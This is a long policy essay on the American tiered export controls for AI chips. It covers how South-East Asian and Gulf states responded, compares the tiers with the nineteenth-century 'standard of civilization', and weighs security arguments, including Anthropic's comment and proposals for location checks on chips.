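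Singapore's government did not openly challenge the listing. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the American official in charge of export controls on 17 November, the day after the announcement. CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026) says they agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued "trusted access".

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using their chips. He also said that Singapore expected companies there to comply with other countries' export controls, but that enforcing those controls was not its job. This distinction protects Singapore's legal position, because the duty stays with the companies and Singapore does not adopt American law as its own. It matters less to a data-centre owner, who would face an American inspection either way.

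Malaysia had much more to lose from tighter chip rules than Singapore did. In CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026), Wong explains that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, and that Singapore could manage the effects of such rules. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

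Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation on 1 December. "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," he said, according to The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026). This was the clearest offer of influence any of the five countries had received. But Helberg works for the State Department, and Singapore's own companies still needed licences from the Commerce Department in early December.

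*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce as saying the country was "prepared" and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want to become a route for American goods to reach China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without the expected chips, which suggests the chips were never installed there. The raid helped the American investigation, but it also gave Washington more reason to consider Indonesia a diversion risk. Governments that look harder for smuggling usually find more of it, so ranking importing countries by number of cases can penalize those that cooperate.

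### Chinese technology and domestic computing

Chinese chips are the most direct alternative to American ones. On 19 May 2025, six days after the US Commerce Department warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would run a national AI system on them, with 3,000 in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the project was private and that the government had not endorsed it.

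Chinese models have proved easier to adopt. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two months later a Singaporean government programme based its new South-East Asian language model on another Alibaba model, after relying on American ones for earlier versions. Neither country needed the US government's permission for this or gave up American chips. G42 won its authorization for 35,000 GB300s two months after K2 Think appeared.

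Countries have also spent more on computing at home. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that many governments are now concerned with controlling how AI is built and used within their borders, which was once a niche concern. India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024 and soon offered researchers and start-ups more than 30,000 chips at subsidized prices. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

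These programmes give governments more say over who uses the machines and for what. They do little to reduce dependence on Washington, since India bought mostly American-designed chips and the EU's plans need chips of the same class. If BIS reimposed a cap, India could keep its chips but would struggle to replace them.

Malaysia is trying to learn to design its own chips. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for technology and training. By July 2026 four Malaysian companies had received six approvals to use Arm's technology, according to The Star's *Four Malaysian companies receive six Arm technology access approvals, says Akmal Nasrullah* (2026). This is a small start, and any advanced chip they designed would still have to be made in a factory such as TSMC's, which the foreign direct product rule covers. Harithas adds that Arm's designs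 are also subject to American restrictions. He suggests that countries could use RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, but acknowledges that most work on RISC-V chips for AI is at an early stage.

### Whether countries drifted from American control

Harithas predicted in February 2025 that Tier 2 countries would publicly accept the framework but privately resent it. He expected them to first try to get into Tier 1 and buy whatever chips they could. Over time, some might work together on a "Third Way", building their own modest chips and systems that were good enough for most uses. He also expected open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, to give countries a way to avoid American control.

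Part of his reasoning was that governments could tolerate being behind but would resent a rule designed to keep them there. He compared the framework unfavourably with telling every American child that they could become president. The same month, Hmaidi and Chang predicted that countries would dislike the rules but follow them, because nobody else could supply high-end chips in quantity.

The short-term predictions in both forecasts have mostly come true. Malaysia told its data centres to comply within two days of the November announcement, and Singapore offered inspections. Defending the condition on American companies, Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. The Gulf states moved closer to American suppliers and committed very large sums to the relationship.

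There is much less sign of a Third Way. The five countries on the November list negotiated separately rather than as a group. This is understandable, because a country that gets an exemption alone may attract the data centres that its neighbours lose.

The forecast has been more accurate about open-weight models. Developers in Singapore and Abu Dhabi chose Alibaba's models because they were good and free to adapt, not because of the framework's control on model weights, which Washington never enforced. This weakens one form of American influence but leaves American control over chips intact.

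The larger forecast has not been fairly tested, because the policy it was about never took full effect. Harithas expected the Trump administration to keep and probably expand the framework. Instead, most Tier 2 countries had eighteen months without enforced caps, which removed much of their reason to look elsewhere. Only the five countries listed in November 2026 have since faced new country-wide licence requirements, and the three weeks since then are far too short a time to design a chip or replace a supplier.

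Harithas named three conditions for American control to last. Complying had to be less burdensome than switching suppliers, other chips had to remain too inefficient to compete, and China's industry had to develop more slowly than Washington expected. The November rule has made the first condition harder to meet in South-East Asia. A Malaysian company that cannot get a loan or a delivery date for Nvidia chips has a stronger reason to consider Huawei's than it had in October. Its main obstacles are the American warning about Ascend chips and uncertainty about whether Huawei can supply enough of them.

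### Compliance, money or strategic value

| Country | What it did | Its position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, Switzerland | Complained about their tier | No general licence requirement |
| India | Complained, and agreed on an AI infrastructure plan with Washington | No general licence requirement |
| United Arab Emirates | Promised security measures and investment; G42 broke with Chinese partners | Licence required, with large sales approved |
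| Saudi Arabia | Pledged investment; Humain accepted security conditions | Licence required, with large sales approved |
| Singapore | Investigated Megaspeed and offered to help with American checks | Licence required unless the company is American-owned; special arrangements under discussion |
| Malaysia | Introduced export permits and told data centres to comply | Licence required unless the company is American-owned |
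| Indonesia | Raided Megaspeed's subsidiary | Licence required unless the company is American-owned |
| Thailand | Promised closer scrutiny of data centres | Licence required unless the company is American-owned |

Adopting the laws and policies that Washington wanted poorly explains which countries gained better access to AI. Malaysia introduced a permit rule and Singapore cooperated with investigators, yet both faced tighter restrictions than the year before. Poland got relief from restrictions without having to pass a new law.

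It is a better explanation if it means keeping chips from reaching China. The price evidence points to large flows of valuable servers through Malaysia and Indonesia, and Malaysia's own trade minister could not say who was importing them. On this reading, BIS gave governments little credit for effort if chips still reached China. That is a reasonable way to run an export control, but it holds governments responsible for smuggling they may be unable to stop. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that controls on one group of countries would shift smuggling to others, perhaps to India or Latin America. If that happened, a country could lose access because smugglers had moved there from a neighbour with better enforcement.

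Money and strategic value explain the Gulf deals better than compliance does. The UAE and Saudi Arabia had been on the list of risky destinations since 2023, and G42's former Chinese ties had worried American officials for years. The main change in 2025 was that a new president wanted investment and saw chip sales as a way to get it. The Saudi authorization came a day after the larger pledge, which fits this account. The deals still included security promises, and the UAE might have got nothing without them.

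The Gulf states offered both money and strategic value, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. They had capital, cheap energy and land for data centres that American companies wanted to use, and Washington preferred that they buy from Nvidia rather than Huawei. Singapore, a long-standing security partner, also had strategic value but was still listed. This suggests that strategic value alone was not enough once a country was at the centre of a smuggling scandal, though one case is weak evidence.

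For most Tier 2 countries, none of the three explains the change. Poland, India and Switzerland gained access because a new administration disliked its predecessor's rule, and they would have gained it even if they had said nothing.

Without the terms of the Gulf agreements, nobody outside the governments can tell whether the United States accepted weaker safeguards from countries that paid more. The best evidence of what improves a country's access would be the licence decisions for companies in the five listed countries. If Singaporean companies start to receive licences while similar Malaysian ones do not, Singapore's offer of inspections would be a plausible reason, but so would its smaller data-centre industry, which would be easier to oversee.

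## Testing the comparison point by point

Nobody appears to have applied the phrase "standard of civilization" to controls on chips or AI models. Several writers have described the controls as a hierarchy, an empire or a form of colonialism, but none compares the two regimes in full. The comparison below is therefore based on the treaties, textbooks and regulations themselves.

### Published comparisons

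Kumar's article in Völkerrechtsblog comes closest to this comparison. He calls the tiers a legal hierarchy built by one state and says they match countries' existing alignment with the United States "with uncomfortable fidelity". But his historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he mentions neither consular courts nor the nineteenth-century jurists. He also argues that the tiers undermine the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986, because an American executive order can in effect cancel it. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states as a treaty does, so this argument works better as a description of who holds power than as a legal argument.

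Two papers from 2026 go further and describe rich countries as holding back poor ones. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), which draws on a workshop about the chip industry, says that high costs and export restrictions exclude smaller nations and the Global South from AI. It concludes that the AI race is reproducing "colonial dynamics of resource extraction and technological dependency". This claim concerns economic relations across a whole industry, and the American tiers are only a small part of those relations.

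*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes controls based on computing power more directly. It argues that institutions in the Global North have defined what counts as security, and that the result for the Global South is "enforced technological underdevelopment" and dependence on rented foreign services. The charge of dependence is fair, because under the 2025 framework Tier 2 countries could use the best closed models online but generally could not hold copies of them. But the framework would also have let Malta, a Tier 2 country, import 50,000 H100s, so "underdevelopment" is too strong.

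Harithas compares the framework with empire, but he criticizes it for putting the top tier out of reach. He writes that an empire's benefits "must always seem within reach", even to people who will never get them, because otherwise the empire breeds resentment. In his metaphor, a Tier 2 country could upgrade from coach to business class but never to first. The nineteenth-century powers did better by this measure, because they told Japan and China that full equality was available.

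Other writers describe the hierarchy without referring to empire. Hmaidi and Chang thought the quotas would divide the world into "the good, the bad and those forced to choose sides". TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* attributes a three-tier order to structural power, the ability to set the conditions in which others must act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats chip controls as the possible beginning of a non-proliferation agreement and lists hierarchy among its risks. It predicts that states would take part to keep their access to chips, whether or not they first agreed with the idea. That is probably true, but their signatures would then be little evidence that they thought the terms fair.

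### Eight questions for both regimes

| Question | Standard of civilization | American chip and model rules | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is withheld? | Control of courts and tariffs, and a voice in making the law | Advanced chips and, on paper until November 2026, some model weights | Different |
| Who classifies? | Each treaty power for itself | The US government | Alike |
| Are the criteria published? | Rarely; jurists inferred them | In a sentence or two for countries, in detail for companies | Partly alike |
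| What do they concern? | Religion, customs, courts and administration | Alignment with Washington and control of diversion | Different |
| Can a state move up, and has one? | Yes; Japan took 41 years and China 100 | None has passed a test; most rose when Washington changed its policy | Different |
| Does the bar move? | Yes, over decades | Yes, sometimes several times a year | Alike |
| Is there an appeal? | No | Not for countries | Alike |
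| Does the ranking power gain jurisdiction inside the ranked state? | Yes, over its own citizens | Yes, over chips and whoever holds them | Partly alike |

### What the ranked state loses

The treaties took away powers that a government would otherwise have had over its own territory. The chip rules leave those powers intact and restrict a supply that no foreign government ever controlled. Malaysia could not order a Taiwanese factory to sell it chips even before the rules existed.

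The usual reply is that computing power now matters so much that a country without it is equal only on paper. Kumar calls it the foundational infrastructure of this century's economy. The 2025 framework gives this argument limited support, because it put few limits on small purchases or the online use of American models and mainly blocked the training of the most advanced models. Some defenders of the framework said that few Tier 2 countries would have trained one anyway. Harithas answers that telling a country it was never going to win is quite different from telling it that it may not try. He is right that the second is more insulting, but being barred from competing in one industry is still a much smaller loss than being barred from putting foreigners on trial for theft.

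The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as a worldwide licence requirement, is a better example for Kumar. If such orders became routine, and hospitals and ministries had come to rely on the models, a foreign government could become unable in practice to do some of its work while keeping all its legal powers.

### Who decides, and by what criteria

In both regimes, the governments that classified other states had an interest in the outcome and answered to nobody else. But the nineteenth-century powers each decided separately, and their most-favoured-nation clauses let one reluctant government delay the rest. The United States decides alone, so it can move much faster. One announcement in May 2025 relieved most of Tier 2, and one rule in November 2026 put five countries under new licence requirements within days. A ranked state now has only one government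 to persuade, but it can't seek better terms from another.

American law requires more publication than nineteenth-century practice did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in the framework's preamble that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its governing statute, requires BIS rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS largely met this requirement for companies, which could read limits for each quarter and pages of security conditions. Governments got two short criteria and no account of how BIS had applied them. BIS's announcement of the November 2026 rule did not name the five countries, although the rule itself named them and cited the risk of diversion.

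The vagueness had similar effects in both regimes. If Harithas is right, Tier 1 was for countries whose export controls mirrored American ones. Yet CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* found that American allies often have no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or the Entity List. Some Tier 1 members might therefore have failed that test, much as the slave-owning United States would have failed the standard of civilization. The framework's text required only "measures to prevent diversion", which those allies could have satisfied. Perhaps Poland could have too, and nobody outside Washington can tell why it did not.

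The criteria differ much more clearly in subject matter. Lorimer and Westlake asked what kind of society a state had, including its religion, its marriage customs and whether a European would feel at home in its courts. BIS asked whether a government could stop chips from being diverted and whether firms there would use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. Companies seeking approved status did have to meet a human rights condition, but BIS did not list human rights among its criteria for Tier 1.

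Even so, Tier 1 partly followed the old geography. Of its 18 partners, 12 were in Europe and three were countries that British settlers had largely shaped (Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other three were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Tier 1 included no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, South Asia or South-East Asia. Oppenheim would have found most of the list familiar, although Japan ruled both Korea and Taiwan by 1910.

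But the overlap fails where a ranking by culture should be most reliable. Lorimer gave full recognition to every European state outside the Ottoman Empire and every independent state in the Americas. The framework left out Portugal, Greece, Austria, Switzerland and all of Latin America. Alliances and the location of the chip industry explain the list better than race or religion. The history of those alliances includes empire and the Cold War, so the unequal result is no accident, but it still differs from a rule that treats a people's way of life as evidence against them.

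The two tests are more alike in what they demand of a government. Westlake judged African and American peoples by whether they could meet needs that Europeans had brought with them, such as protecting mining claims. The United States judges Malaysia partly by whether it can keep American-controlled chips out of China, a problem Malaysia has only because the United States restricts sales to China. In both cases a government can run its own country tolerably well and still fail, because the test measures how useful it is to foreign powers.

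The claim that a ranking benefits those it ranks also survives in a weaker form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the framework was consistent with American support for global development. The mandate powers had made a similar claim about their "sacred trust". But BIS openly put American security first and never claimed to be preparing Tier 2 countries for a fuller place in the world.

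### Moving up while the bar moves

The old regime offered states a larger reward for meeting its standard. A state that satisfied the powers regained jurisdiction over foreigners on its soil and, in time, control of its tariffs. Under the framework, a government could gain at most a larger cap within Tier 2, and no government received one.

In practice, states rose for similar reasons under both regimes. HKW's essay repeats a remark attributed to a Japanese diplomat after the victory over Russia, that Europeans admitted Japan to their councils once it had matched them "in scientific butchery". The remark is unfair to Japan's legal reforms, and the main treaties came before that victory, but it is partly true of prestige. The Gulf states' money helped them in a similar way in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed the same logic when it recommended keeping country tiers but treating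 India, Israel and Poland better because they were major American partners. It also recommended using chips as leverage with undecided states. It did not suggest that those three had better institutions than the countries they would leave behind.

Both regimes also rewarded imitation. Japan and Siam received specific concessions in return for adopting European-style codes. In the chip regime, companies have received more such rewards than governments have. The clearest example is G42, which broke with its Chinese suppliers. Malaysia copied part of American export control in 2025 but still faced a licence requirement sixteen months later.

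The requirements for access change faster now than they did under the standard of civilization. BIS introduced or revised its chip controls in October 2022, October 2023, April, October and December 2024, and January 2025. Harithas estimates that American export control rules grew by most of a thousand pages in 30 months. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* describes "a hell of a lot of uncertainty" since then. A government that began a five-year reform to meet one version of the rules would probably find another in force when it finished.

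The requirements seem to have changed for different reasons in the two cases. The treaty powers' shifting complaints about Chinese justice look like a search for grounds to refuse. There is little sign that BIS raised a requirement because a country was about to meet it. Its requirements changed as chips improved, new administrations took office and smugglers found new routes.

In January 2026, BIS also made it easier to license some chips for China, a rival that had passed no test of conduct. Nineteenth-century governments, whatever their motives, at least felt obliged to explain each concession as a result of progress. Six days after the BIS change, as Kumar notes in Völkerrechtsblog, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would ban sales of newer chips to China for two years.

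### Whether a ranked state can appeal

A state today may have a forum that the states ranked in 1880 lacked, the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit export restrictions. China complained there about American chip controls in December 2022. But the rules exempt measures that a state takes to protect its essential security, and the United States argues that each state judges this for itself. According to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a WTO panel rejected that reading in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine but left governments a great deal of discretion. No panel had applied the rules to AI chips by June 2026, and the WTO's appeal court has stopped functioning.

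If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can appeal within the Commerce Department. That procedure does not cover the regulations themselves, so it cannot change a country's place in the ranking. Ranked countries therefore do not yet have a judge who can rule on their arguments, even though those arguments are better than Siam's were.

### Whose law applies inside the country

Consular courts removed foreigners from local law, whereas American export rules add obligations on top of it. A Malaysian company must obey Malaysian law, and if it wants to keep buying chips, it must also follow the American rules.

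Audits, such as the on-site inspections the framework provided for, are part of this second set of obligations. A consul could have someone arrested in the host country, but an American inspector has no power to force entry to a building in Johor. The United States can instead refuse further chips, put a company on the Entity List or prosecute anyone within reach of its courts.

The nearest equivalent to a capitulation is the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned companies in the five listed countries. It gives foreigners of one nationality an advantage over local people, like the one foreign merchants had in Shanghai when they escaped Chinese taxes. But the Malaysian government can still tax an American data centre, inspect it or refuse it planning permission, while China's government generally could not do these things to a foreign merchant without his consul's agreement.

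### Japan before 1899 and Malaysia today

Michael Moss, the British trader who shot a Japanese guard in 1860, was tried before the British consul. If an American engineer shot a guard at a data centre in Johor today, Malaysian police would arrest the engineer and a Malaysian court would try the case. The US government might complain about the sentence but would not claim jurisdiction.

Suppose the Malaysian owner of that data centre wants to sell its advanced chips to another Malaysian company. The chips would stay in Malaysia, but the sale may still need an American licence, because the rule covers transfers within the five countries as well as exports to them. A Japanese merchant in the 1880s did not need British permission to sell an English loom to his neighbour. American law therefore covers an ordinary sale that the treaty powers would have left alone, but not the crimes that they insisted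 on trying.

Japan's reforms were also much larger than Malaysia's. Japan rewrote its laws on contracts, crime, marriage and inheritance for more than 40 million people, and the new codes applied whether or not a foreigner was involved. Malaysia introduced an export permit for one class of foreign-designed goods, which gave its people little beyond a better chance of keeping their chip supply.

Japan could eventually rely on the text of its 1894 treaty with Britain, but no document sets out what would end Malaysia's licence requirement. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister was waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially before passing them on to data-centre projects. His government had learned of a rule about machines in Malaysia at about the same time as everyone else.

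Both governments had something to bargain with. Japan could let foreigners live and trade outside the treaty ports, which it did in 1899. Malaysia has land, electricity and a chip industry. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also said that American companies' investments gave it leverage. The Straits Times reports that he pointed to Google's $15 billion project and raised the restrictions with Trump, the secretary of state and the US trade representative.

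Anwar also compared American conditions to those of a Saudi investor who financed an oil project in Malaysia and wanted the oil sent to Saudi Arabia for processing. A Japanese minister of the 1880s is unlikely to have described consular courts this way. The treaties were a national humiliation, and Okuma Shigenobu lost a leg in a bomb attack provoked by a plan to put foreign judges on Japan's highest court. The Saudi comparison is too favorable to Washington, since the November rule also governs chips that Malaysian companies have bought. But it suggests that Anwar sees the conditions as a hard commercial bargain, not a denial of Malaysia's standing as a state.

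Poland's case weakens the comparison further. Poland left Tier 2 without revising its legal codes or accepting inspectors, and BIS never enforced its cap. Polish officials had good reason to resent being placed below Spain, but they experienced nothing like Japan's four-decade wait.

### How strong the differences are

People who reject the comparison usually point out that chip rules deny no state legal personality. This is true, but Siam and Japan also had considerable legal personality. They made treaties, exchanged ambassadors and went to war as states, but they lacked full authority at home and equal standing abroad. A better objection is that a chip licence takes away neither of these.

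Democracies in the middle group are weaker evidence against the comparison. Their placement there shows that Washington was not rewarding liberal government as such, and it makes it hard to argue that the tiers simply separated the West from the rest. But the old standard was real even though it also produced odd results, such as including Haiti and excluding Christian Abyssinia.

The framework was on the books for 22 months, but companies never had to obey its caps, while the consular courts lasted for generations and shaped whole legal systems. Still, a regime's duration is better evidence of how much harm it did than of what kind of regime it was. The practice of ranking buyers by country has outlived the framework, and *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that the statute behind it remains intact. Two years also brings more change in AI than it did in nineteenth-century commercial law.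 BIS itself treated twelve months as a whole generation of computing clusters.

### What makes a ranking a standard of civilization

The two regimes are most alike in their unilateral judgement, vague criteria and reward for imitation. These features are also common wherever one side controls something the other needs. A bank decides alone whether to lend, explains its refusals poorly and favours customers who arrange their affairs as it likes. The United States' four-tier system for computer exports, drawn up in 1995, had the same features. They make a regime unequal and can make it oppressive, but they are not enough to show that it applies a standard of civilization, because almost every powerful supplier's terms share them.

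The nineteenth-century doctrine had other features that a bank lacks. A state's legal powers on its own territory depended on a judgement of the state as a whole, based on how its people lived and how it governed them. The judgement also applied across subjects, so a doubt about Siam's courts affected its trade, taxes and seat at conferences. The doctrine also came with a promise that a society which remade itself would become an equal.

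The chip rules have very little of this. A government's access depends mostly on whether it prevents diversion and on its relations with Washington. The rules leave its legal powers in place and do not promise equality. On these grounds they are an unequal export regime rather than a standard of civilization, although the exemption for American companies and the control of sales between local firms resemble the unequal treaties.

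Whether the framework counts as a standard of civilization depends on which scholar's definition is used. Fidler looks for Western values that serve as a rallying point and as a measure of supposedly backward countries. The framework hardly fits, since it ranked Portugal below Spain without criticizing how Portugal lived. Buzan's idea of conditionality covers the chip rules, but it also covers aid, loans and NATO membership. HKW's essay argues that pairs of terms such as developed and developing, or civil and rogue, have replaced civilized and uncivilized. "Trusted" and "diversion risk" could be another such pair. But the essay also says that each pair comes with a project to transform the people in the lower group, and the United States has shown little interest in changing anything in Malaysia other than its customs records.

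This judgement could change if the rules do. The Commerce Department has said that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, so a country's failure to control chips could affect the rest of its trade. If Washington also made access depend on a country's general laws, or if its allies used the same list to decide who could join treaties or sit on international bodies, the ranking would start to apply to the state itself. Frequent orders like the one to Anthropic could have a similar effect without any change in legal status, once governments needed the models to run their courts and tax offices.

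## Whether ranking countries for AI access can be justified

An export rule can treat countries unequally for good reasons. France can refuse to sell missile parts to a country that can pay for them without insulting that country's standing as a state. Whether the American chip rules are defensible depends on how much danger they prevent and how they treat buyers who have done nothing wrong.

### The case for ranking

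A state may generally decide what leaves its territory, so foreign buyers have no right to American chips. This argument is strongest for goods shipped from the United States and weaker for a sale between two companies in Malaysia, where Washington relies on its claim to control goods made with American technology.

The main argument for ranking countries is that advanced AI can be dangerous. In the 2025 framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a model trained on data about chemicals or biological sequences, which could help someone without expert knowledge design and produce a weapon cheaply. BIS had concluded in 2022 that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use advanced AI to plan operations, jam signals and monitor citizens. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds disinformation and the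 theft of algorithms to these dangers.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon. The model, then Anthropic's newest, still made several critical errors. Models have become far more capable since then.

The risk of diversion, rather than these dangers, explains why a rule should rank countries instead of vetting each buyer. Smugglers can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, according to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. American officials cannot investigate every such company, but they can find out whether a government inspects cargo and prosecutes smugglers, so a buyer's location is evidence of risk. A coup may also leave a data centre in a friendly country under a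 hostile regime, and nobody can recall the chips.

Defenders can add that the likely alternative to a ranking is a wider ban. Harithas points out that the framework would have made advanced chips easier to buy in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase had needed a licence. A university in Kazakhstan, for example, could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

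These dangers make a strong case for some controls, but each supports different rules. The risk that criminals will misuse a model supports safeguards on the model and secure storage for its weights. A cap on chips in Portugal would do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal there could use the same model online. The risk that chips will be diverted supports checks in places where chips go missing. Justifying a cap on a country that guards its chips well requires the further argument that only a few trusted states should host the largest clusters.

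### Anthropic's evidence and its interests

Anthropic made that further argument in April 2025, when it urged the Trump administration to keep the framework. It expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first nation to build such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Anthropic cited estimates by Epoch AI that American developers were increasing their training computation fivefold a year and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese computation would grow more than fourfold in three years. But Chinese growth had slowed in late 2021, about a year before the first American chip controls, so the controls cannot have started the slowdown. The figures are also weak evidence about Tier 2, since they concern controls on China.

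Some of the smuggling examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic mentioned a smuggler who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but they were Intel desktop processors. It also described a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. That is about $226 a chip, compared with roughly $23,500 for an H100 by Anthropic's own figures. The company involved was from South Korea, which the framework put in Tier 1. Singapore's prosecution of an alleged $390 million server scheme and the price data on servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence.

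Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It wrote that American developers were short of chips and that in the near term there would not be enough to build both in the United States and overseas. Chips that did not go to Johor could therefore go to companies like Anthropic, and a Tier 2 company without a large cluster could not train a competing model. Anthropic was open about its economic aim of having AI infrastructure built "in America and by American firms".

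None of this makes Anthropic's security argument wrong. The company also proposed letting countries with strong data-centre security and export controls move between tiers, which was more generous than the framework. For countries with a high risk of smuggling, it proposed agreements under which they would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. But it also wanted to reduce the 1,700-chip allowance for small orders, which would have hurt ordinary buyers in every Tier 2 country.

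### Burga's proposal to put conditions on the chip

Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would make access depend more on the chip's security features. He proposed lowering the small-order allowance in less trusted countries from 1,700 H100s per company per year to 200. A company could still buy 1,700 if the chips had a "High Security" certificate, which BIS would grant to chip models with features that made smuggling or misuse harder.

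The simplest such feature is the location check that the framework had suggested to validated end users, which times a chip's reply to a secure server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor in 2 milliseconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, about 300,000 km per second, so the chip can be at most 300 km away, allowing for the trip there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay a reply but not speed it up. If someone took the chip offline, BIS would notice that it had stopped replying. A smuggler could also try to make another machine answer in the chip's place, but Burga thinks this would be very difficult on a large scale.

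He compares the idea to a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export controls if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. The large American cloud companies then built services that met the standard. A similar incentive could lead chip designers to add security features at little cost to the government.

Burga's plan would still rank countries. He would not offer China or Russia easier access, even to certified chips, because a determined state might defeat the safeguards. His list of less trusted countries includes those that BIS already controlled in 2023, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. He chose these six using modelling of where diversion was likely, and wanted officials to revise the list as location checks produced better evidence. BIS put four of the six on its November 2026 list.

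The plan's main weakness is Burga's further suggestion that chips should need a renewable licence to run at full speed, so that BIS could limit their use after a sale. This could let Washington slow down a Malaysian company's chips during an unrelated trade dispute. A location check, which shows Washington where the chips are, is a reasonable condition of sale, but a renewable licence would need much stronger limits on when the United States could use it.

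### Objections and replies

#### Sovereign equality

Kumar argues in Völkerrechtsblog that the tiers undermine sovereign equality. The reply is that Article 2(1) of the UN Charter gives states equal legal standing but does not entitle them to equal supplies, just as a country without oil has the same legal standing as oil-rich Norway.

This reply is right about purchases from abroad but less convincing about transfers within another country, because American law then governs a transaction that the other state already regulates. The United States may have good reasons for that, but it owes the other state an explanation, and the 2025 framework did not include one for Portugal.

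#### The right to development

Kumar derives the right to development from both sovereign equality and the UN's 1986 declaration. The legal argument is hard to sustain against the United States, which cast the only vote against the declaration.

A better reply to the development objection is that countries can benefit from AI without owning advanced chips. BIS put no new limits on using models over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could use an American model to help read scans. But development also includes learning to build things and earning money from them. If Kenyan companies can only rent access, much of the income and experience will go to the owners of the data centres. The development objection is therefore fairly strong against any cap tighter than security requires, but weak against a licence requirement that honest buyers can meet.

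#### Dependence on Washington's goodwill

Harithas expected well-funded Tier 2 countries to resent depending on the US government's goodwill for their AI plans. He also thought the dependence would deepen. Once a company has stored its data with an American cloud provider and trained its staff on Nvidia's software, switching to Huawei is slow and expensive.

Supporters of the rules can answer that these countries already depended on a few chip companies, and that published limits would at least tell them what to expect. This argument was reasonable in January 2025, but Washington has since badly weakened it by announcing that it would not enforce the limits, leaving them in the regulations for eighteen months, and then introducing different ones. As Kumar observes, companies cannot remove this uncertainty by complying, because the rules may change.

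#### "You are not allowed to try"

Harithas objected to the defence that few Tier 2 countries would have trained a leading model anyway. Nobody has to justify to a country the prediction that it would not succeed, but a cap is a prohibition, and whoever imposes it should be able to say what harm it prevents.

The defence also undermines itself, because the cap prevented little if almost no Tier 2 country would have trained such a model, and it imposed a real loss on these countries if several would have.

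A better defence is that the rule restricted places as well as nationalities, since American companies also needed permission to train the largest models in Tier 2 countries, though they could still train them at home. Harithas also considers the argument that human-level AI may be so close and so dangerous that offending these countries is acceptable. That could justify a short, strict limit, but it is a poor reason for a permanent one because it depends on a period of unusual danger.

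### Security and the commercial lead

The rules combine security with commercial advantage, partly because American law also combines them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats technological leadership as a matter of national security and requires officials to keep assessing how controls affect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November 2026 rule combined the protection of sensitive technology with a commitment to promote American technology worldwide.

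The two aims do overlap. Sales pay for research, and a country whose companies lead an industry can set its security standards. If China overtook the United States in AI, the loss would be military as well as commercial.

The leadership argument can justify keeping chips from a rival such as China, but it does not justify steering customers in friendly countries such as Poland to American cloud companies. A Polish-owned data centre that Chinese companies cannot use does not help China's army. Harithas thought the framework would steer customers in this way by making American cloud companies the default source of advanced computing power.

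One way to separate the motives is to compare two hypothetical data centres in Johor, one American-owned and one Japanese-owned, with identical guards, customers and location checks. Under the November rule, only the Japanese company's supplier needs a licence. BIS can point out that it has more legal power over an American company, but it could ask the Japanese company to accept the same reports and audits by contract. If the company agreed and its supplier still needed a licence, the difference in treatment would look like commercial protection.

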